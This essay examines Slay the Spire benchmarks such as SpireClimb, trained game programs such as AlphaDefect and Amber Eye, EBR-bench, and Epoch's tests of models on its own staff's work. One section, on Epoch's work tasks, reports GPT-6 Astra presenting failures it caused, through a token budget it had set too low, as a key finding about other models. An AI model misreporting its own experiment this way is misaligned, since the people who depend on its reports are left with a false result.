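AlphaDefect treats choices outside fights differently from moves inside them because the effects of those choices appear later. In the usual method, a decision's weight for a later surprise shrinks by 5% with every decision in between. If the program took a card, picked the next room and won a fight of 40 moves there, the card choice would get only 12% of the full weight for the result. AlphaDefect skips the moves inside fights when it counts steps for such choices, so the card choice gets 95%. Chen and colleagues stopped their test of this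 feature early, so its contribution is unknown.

During training, the part of the network that estimates future reward receives hidden information about the true draw order and the coming encounters. This helps it distinguish losses caused by bad moves from those caused by bad draws. The part that scores moves never receives this information.

In the hardest fights, AlphaDefect can also search ahead. It skips the search when its top move already has a probability of 90% or more. With the Defect, the Regent and the Silent, it searches only in the two final boss fights. It compares up to four moves in at most 32 simulated continuations, reshuffling the unseen cards and playing 12 decisions ahead in each. It replaces the network's first choice only when another move looks clearly better. With the other three characters, it uses a different search in all boss and elite fights.

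### AlphaDefect's results

Chen and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 to 3,000 seeds that it had not played in training. The last column gives the win rate in uploaded human runs with the same character and version.

| Character | Version | Training decisions | Without search | With search | Uploaded human runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0.111.0 | 6.7 billion | 76.7% | 80.3% | 14.8% |
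| Regent | 0.111.0 | 2.1 billion | 74.1% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Silent | 0.111.0 | 1.3 billion | 71.3% | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Ironclad | 0.113.1 | 1.4 billion | 67.9% | 73.1% | 10.9% |
| Necrobinder | 0.113.1 | 1.4 billion | 63.1% | 67.6% | 11.5% |
| Fool | 0.113.1 | 1.3 billion | 62.2% | 68.0% | 13.4% |

With its best character, AlphaDefect wins about 80% of its runs, which would put it among the top few percent of regular uploaders. Top players still do better if the estimate that they win 95% of runs is about right.

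The researchers had also used some of the test seeds to choose which network or search setting to report, which can inflate the results. When they repeated the tests on 1,000 fresh seeds for five of the characters, the win rates without search stayed within two percentage points of those in the table. The Necrobinder's row already used fresh seeds.

Access to hidden information doesn't explain the results either. Chen and colleagues found that their search had leaked some of it, but fixing the leak lowered the Fool's win rate with search only from 68.4% to 68.0%. Smaller leaks remain, but they can't affect the win rates without search. A search that deliberately used the true future gained only about three points more than the normal one.

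A program might also win more often in a test version of the game than in the released version. To check this, the researchers had AlphaDefect play the released version on a public livestream in November, with a mod passing it the state of the game. It won 645 of 866 runs, or 74%, close to the 642.5 wins expected from the earlier tests. The livestream included no runs with the Necrobinder.

AlphaDefect's skill depends heavily on being able to tell cards apart. Chen and colleagues hid the identities of cards, relics and enemies from their partly trained Ironclad network but left numbers such as hit points and damage visible. The network won no test runs and none of the 86,400 runs the researchers used to monitor its progress, while an unchanged copy won 57.3%. A power such as Demon Form deals no damage on the turn it is played, so a network given only the numbers for that turn has little basis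 for choosing it.

That experiment removed the identities from a network that had learned to rely on them, but a network trained without them from the start might learn another way to win. Removing the extra practice fights, which took up half of AlphaDefect's copies of the game, made no measurable difference at the same stage.

### Amber Eye and searching without the seed

Amber Eye plays the original game with one character, the Ironclad. Its developer, 8e9f, trained it from scratch on a desktop computer for about a month. In that time it played about 13.8 million games, or roughly five a second. A person playing one game an hour without stopping would need almost 1,600 years to play that many.

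The method follows AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go without human games. A neural network identifies promising moves and estimates how good a position is, and a search uses both to select which continuations to examine. The network then trains on the results of the search and of finished games, which improves the next search. Amber Eye's network began with almost no information about the rules.

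Unlike a chess program, Amber Eye can't work out exactly what position will follow a move, because 8e9f gave it no access to the seed or the state of the game's random number generator. A search can deal with this by treating every hidden outcome as a chance event and weighing the possibilities.

Suppose the Ironclad has 2 energy and faces a slime with 15 hit points that intends to attack for 12. He holds two Defends and a Pommel Strike, which uses 1 energy, deals 9 damage and draws a card. Four of the ten cards in his draw pile are Strikes, and the other six can't attack or block. If he plays both Defends, he loses 2 hit points and the slime keeps its 15. If he plays Pommel Strike, there is a 40% chance that he draws a Strike and kills the slime before it attacks. Otherwise he plays a Defend, loses 7 hit points and leaves the slime with 6. The search should value Pommel Strike at the weighted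 average of these two outcomes, including an average loss of 4.2 hit points.

A program with access to the seed could determine which card was on top, so it would never have to take that gamble. Amber Eye has to weigh the extra damage against an average of 2.2 more hit points, and its choice should depend on the fights to come.

Amber Eye won 90 of 100 runs at Ascension 20 with the Heart, including 19 in a row. The 95% interval for its win rate is 83% to 94%, so its true rate may be slightly higher or lower than the 85% that Mantell and Stewart give for top players. Their figure may also cover all four of the original game's characters, while Amber Eye's skill is known for only one of them.

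8e9f uploaded videos of all 100 games, so anyone can check them. The developer thinks its style is unlike that of any player they have watched. One winning approach was a loop built around three copies of the card Reckless Charge.

### Trained programs that rarely win

Training a program only for Slay the Spire doesn't guarantee a high win rate. The programs in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* also learned with PPO from the game's own code, using about 1.0 to 1.8 billion decisions per character. They won 8% of 12,800 runs at Ascension 10, averaged over five characters. Their best result was 15.6% with the Ironclad, while AlphaDefect won 67.9% with the same character after a similar amount of training.

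These programs are designed to be fast. They choose each move in about 25 milliseconds on one processor core and can play a winning run in half a minute. But AlphaDefect without search also evaluates its network just once per move, so speed can't explain the difference.

The details of training probably matter more. AlphaDefect's Defect rose from 12.6% to 29.4% after the researchers began sending runs to the learning process in short segments instead of whole. The Silent rose from 29% to 47%, and later from 53% to 63%, after they made each learning step smaller and based it on more games. Some of these gains came simply from further training, and the two teams' programs played different versions of the game.

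Spire Mentor, by contrast, relies mainly on search, running about 8,000 simulations for each decision in a fight. Its developer reports an average win rate of 14.0% at Ascension 10 over 2,500 runs. When the zero-search researchers ran it on their own copy of the game, it won 8.8% of 2,000 runs. One likely reason for the difference is that, according to the researchers, the developer's copy still gave out rewards after the first of the two final bosses. A new card or relic at that point makes the second fight easier. Spire Mentor's simulations gave it almost no advantage over the zero-search programs, which won 8.2% of runs on the same 2,000 seeds.

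Astra's 35% in SpireClimb is well above all of these rates. That ranking is uncertain, though, because Astra lost all 11 of its games in the zero-search researchers' own text-based test. At base difficulty in the original game, language models have a clearer lead over at least one older program, Bottled AI, which Chen and colleagues describe as following handwritten rules between fights and using search during them. Its reported win rates are 20% to 52%, depending on the character, compared with Astra's 98%.

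### The programs beside SpireClimb

All results in this table are for the hardest standard setting of the game in question.

| Player | Game and version | Difficulty | Interface | Training on the game | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Original | Ascension 20, with Heart | Screen | None reported | 20% |
| Amber Eye, Ironclad only | Original | Ascension 20, with Heart | Game data through a mod | 13.8 million games | 90% |
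| Top human players | Original | Ascension 20 | Screen | Own experience | About 85% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sequel, 0.107.1 | Ascension 10 | Screen, with wiki | None reported | 35% |
| Zero-search programs | Sequel, 0.107.1 | Ascension 10 | Game data | 1.0–1.8 billion decisions per character | 8% |
| Spire Mentor | Sequel, 0.107.1 | Ascension 10 | Game data | Trained for choices between fights | 9–14% |
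| AlphaDefect, no search | Sequel, 0.111.0 and 0.113.1 | Ascension 10 | Game data | 1.3–6.7 billion decisions per character | 62–77% |
| AlphaDefect, with search | Sequel, 0.111.0 and 0.113.1 | Ascension 10 | Game data | Same | 68–80% |
| Players who upload runs | Sequel, 0.111.0 and 0.113.1 | Ascension 10 | Screen | Own experience | 11–20% |
| Top human players | Sequel | Ascension 10 | Screen | Own experience | About 95% (estimate) |

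Amber Eye and AlphaDefect show that a player can win far more often than today's language models without knowing what the game will deal next. Much of the gap could come from practice. Both programs trained on this one task and played more games than any person could, but there is no report that OpenAI trained Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol specifically on Slay the Spire.

The interface also favours the programs. They never misread a number or miss a click, and AlphaDefect gets much of its arithmetic done for it. But playing through a screen is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since Astra didn't win when it played through text either. Amber Eye also examines far more positions before each move than a language model could in its reasoning.

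But the trained programs are narrow. AlphaDefect's network for the Fool won no runs as the Necrobinder, while the same Astra model can play every character in both games. The programs' win rates also fall quickly as the game gets harder. In the sequel's new Dread mode, the better of two Defect networks won 16.8% of its runs, even though it had trained in that mode after learning the standard game.

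AI coding assistants, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote almost all of AlphaDefect's software and operated the training runs. Qiyue Chen, who led the project, set the goals, chose among approaches and approved every change to the training. Under Chen's direction, the assistants built a player that wins about twice as often as any language model has on the sequel in SpireClimb.

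## What the scores say about other long tasks

Mantell and Stewart suggest that a model that does well on SpireClimb "may be better positioned to take on computer-based work", because it has to operate a computer to play. This is probably right for some kinds of work, but the claim is weaker for jobs where the hard part is deciding what to do and judging whether the result is good.

### What a run has in common with office work

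OpenAI lists updating customer records among the tasks GPT-6 Astra can take over. Suppose a company asks a model to correct 300 customers' addresses in an old database program. For each customer, the model has to find the record on the screen, click the right field, type the address, save it and check the result. At five actions per customer, this takes 1,500 actions, nearly as many as a full run of Slay the Spire. A model that often misclicks or forgets where it was will do badly at both.

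Other jobs share the game's uncertainty. A shop manager who orders winter coats in August doesn't know how cold the winter will be, much as a player who upgrades a card instead of resting doesn't know which fight comes next.

Mistakes matter more in some tasks than in others, though. A model that made one uncorrected mistake every 200 actions would make about eight per run, and at base difficulty it might still win with a strong deck. In the database, the same error rate would leave seven or eight customers with wrong addresses, and the errors might go unnoticed until parcels went missing. A 98% win rate therefore doesn't prove that Astra is accurate enough for this job. Direct tests of computer use, such as OSWorld 2.0, are better evidence, and Astra still fails more than a quarter of the tasks there.

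### What the game leaves out

In Slay the Spire, the goal never changes, and the player can see whether they have reached it. An office worker may be asked to "make a chart of these results for the newsletter" and have to decide which result matters most, what readers already know and when the chart is clear enough. The worker gets no automatic signal that the chart is good, so someone with poor judgement may think a bad one is finished.

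The game also involves no other people. A player never has to ask a client what they meant, or notice that a manager's instructions contradict last week's. Players don't have to guess what enemies will do next either, because the game shows them.

The work on AlphaDefect was divided this way, with Chen setting the goals and AI assistants doing the coding. The assistants might have managed some of Chen's part too, but the project didn't test that.

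Epoch AI gives a similar warning about benchmarks of economically valuable work, and the warning applies even more strongly to a card game. The tasks in those benchmarks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would mean that people delegate more of their work to AI, as programmers already do, not that AI could take over whole professions.

### EBR-bench and learning from practice

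Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test of whether models get better at a task by doing it. The test is the closest comparison to SpireClimb because *Earthborne Rangers* is also a long game of deck-building and turn-by-turn tactics. The models play through text, and each playthrough covers five in-game days with 21 objectives to discover and complete.

In Epoch AI's first tests, published in July 2026, models played the game 10 or 30 times in a row and could take notes. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted toward the score, so the models could use the earlier ones to experiment. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an experienced human player's 20 objectives. Newer models beat those from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher level.

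Part of the trouble was tactical, as the models often chased objectives recklessly instead of dealing with threats first. Fatigue, the game's version of damage, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and lasts around 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and lasted fewer than eight rounds, which is closer to random play than to expert play. Fujiwara describes the models as cautious in Slay the Spire, so how much risk they take may depend on the game.

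The models also experimented too little. The game has 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Yet the models used their most-used type in at least half of their practice playthroughs, and sometimes in all of them. Even a guide with an experienced player's advice raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a later, more detailed guide helped more.

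GPT-6 Astra achieved its later perfect scores with an overpowered card that let it avoid much of the usual work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting its potential, but the best of Epoch's human testers had found the same approach. Epoch AI considered the approach legitimate but banned the card in September because it wanted to measure learning in general rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick".

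A model would have learned from practice if it discovered the trick in its fourth game and wrote it down for the fifth. But it could also spot the trick while reading the card list before its first game, which would show good analysis rather than learning from practice.

To separate the two, Epoch compares a model given ten playthroughs with the same model given only two, taking the better of the last two scores in each case. If a model completes 9 and 11 objectives when it has only two playthroughs, and 12 and 14 in the last two of ten, its learning score is 14 − 11 = 3. Because both results are the better of two scores, picking the luckier game doesn't favour the longer series.

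Learning scores were around zero or negative when an outside audit took place in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from extra practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 models have since also improved over ten playthroughs. The title of Epoch's July report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, is therefore out of date.

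The gains from practice are still fairly small and uncertain, and Epoch now samples each model only five times. The results also depend on compaction, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary. Making GPT-5.5 compact its history earlier raised its score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, about as much as several newer models gained from practice. Extending the series from 10 playthroughs to 18 had little effect, whereas a person can need dozens to master the game.

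Note-taking was one weakness. The auditors, from Generality Labs, found that agents contradicted themselves in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* similarly reports that the models never wrote down that they were unsure how doom worked. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it wants to know whether models keep useful notes without being told to. That choice seems right for a test of readiness for work, but EBR-bench may therefore understate what models could learn with more help.

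### Does SpireClimb test learning?

SpireClimb measures how well a model plays, not how much it improves. A model with a 20% chance of winning each of 100 runs would have the same expected score as one whose chance rose steadily from zero to 40% over those runs, though the second would be much more promising as an employee.

A model can learn within a run, such as by finding out what an unfamiliar relic does. But the most useful lessons often come from the fight that kills it, and they can help only if it carries them into another run. ARC Prize deals with part of this problem in its puzzle games by counting how many actions a model needs. It points out that a score based only on completion wouldn't show how efficiently the model had learned, and SpireClimb's win rate is such a score.

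Epoch could turn SpireClimb into a learning test by letting models keep notes from run to run, but it would be expensive. If practice doubled a model's win rate from 20% to 40%, testers would need about 80 scored runs with practice and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they scored only the last two runs in each series of ten, the practised group alone would need 40 series, or 400 runs. EBR-bench gets more information from each game because it counts objectives, and SpireClimb could do something similar by recording the floor on which each run ends.

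The sequel would suit such a test better than the original if the models had no access to the wiki. A model that starts with a good strategy for the Ironclad has less to learn from playing him.

### NetHack and other long games

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won *NetHack*, a notoriously difficult 1987 dungeon game in which death normally ends the attempt. It succeeded on its third attempt, with a harness it had built itself and access to the game's source code.

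Winning with access to the source code is different from winning an unfamiliar game, because the code contains the exact rules, including odds that a normal player has to guess. A model can look up what a monster does before meeting it. The harness may be more relevant to work than the victory, because a model that builds a tool for a long task, uses it and eventually succeeds is doing something close to software engineering.

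Winning on the third attempt doesn't show that Astra learned from the first two. A player with a constant one-in-three chance of winning each attempt would also need three attempts on average.

Astra has also done well in *Balatro*, a deck-building game based on poker hands. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that the bot repeatedly beat the hardest difficulty, using Python, a programming language, for its calculations. Astra lost most of its runs at the hardest setting of both games in SpireClimb. Better arithmetic tools might improve those results, but *Balatro* is too different from the SpireClimb games to show that.

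*Minecraft*, in which players mostly set their own goals, gave a more mixed result. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour test. It began farming potatoes after a Creeper, an exploding monster, blew it up. Growing food is sensible in *Minecraft*, but hours of it suggest that the model had stopped working toward its larger goal. In Slay the Spire, the map keeps moving the player toward the boss, so a model can't get sidetracked like this.

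### Epoch's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch also tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart say that each model got about the same context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

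In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye say that if an employee had submitted work that scored 65%, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A bad plan in Slay the Spire eventually kills the character, but nothing stopped Astra from finishing the experiment and reporting a false result.

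In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graphic. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple chart. The model apparently could not judge how much to leave out.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a newer round of tests from November. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious handicap in any job where they have to check their own work.

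Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's didn't change, assuming the tasks and grading stayed the same. Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, so its averages can understate progress. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### General ability or clear rules?

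Astra's 98% at base difficulty and its 65% on Epoch's work tasks don't show that it is much better at games, because SpireClimb gives nothing for a good attempt that fails, while the work tasks give partial credit. If Epoch scored its work tasks the way SpireClimb is scored, even the best models would get close to zero. Similarly, when Astra played the sequel at Ascension 10 through text, it won no games but got about 70% of the way through a run on average. Epoch's work tasks therefore look more like the game's hardest setting than its easiest.

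This also affects how quickly models might become useful. Suppose that a task has ten criteria and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Under this model, acceptable work could go from rare to common quite suddenly, as wins at base difficulty did. But the criteria probably aren't equally hard, and Hong and colleagues warn that AI models may be meeting the easier ones. If an AI model always meets the same six or seven criteria and never meets the rest, neither more attempts nor greater reliability at what it can already do will make its work acceptable.

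Many scores have improved together, which may reflect a general rise in ability. Astra won nearly every run at base difficulty and also did better than its predecessor at operating a computer. The two models with the best SpireClimb scores were also near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in October.

The index doesn't fully explain SpireClimb scores, however. Mantell and Stewart don't name the tested models that won almost none of their runs at Ascension 20. If Opus 5.5 was among them, it did much worse than Astra in the game despite tying with it on the index. They also give no correlation between SpireClimb scores and the index. For EBR-bench, Epoch AI publishes a chart that compares each model's score with the one predicted from its general ability, and a similar chart for SpireClimb would help.

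One model can lead another in some subjects and trail it in others, even when answers in all of them are easy to check. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on an earlier version of the index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

A clear result doesn't make a task trivial, either. In MirrorCode, another Epoch benchmark, models work alone for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs from scratch, which is much closer to paid work than playing a card game is. The best score was 56%, according to the 8 July issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

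Both explanations are probably partly right. General progress helps explain why new models improve at games and office tasks at about the same time, and clear rules help explain why a model can win a long game but still misread its own experiment. A high SpireClimb score is therefore better evidence that a model can do jobs like the address database, where someone can specify and check the result, than that it can do research or design.

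Correlations across all models would exaggerate the connection between the game and work tasks, because newer models tend to do better at almost everything. Comparing models with equal general ability would be more informative. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 scores 17 points higher on its work tasks. If Fable 5.2 also won far more runs of Slay the Spire, the game might measure something about work that the index doesn't. If GPT-6.2 Astra won as many or more, that would count against using the game to predict performance at work, though one pair of models couldn't settle the question.
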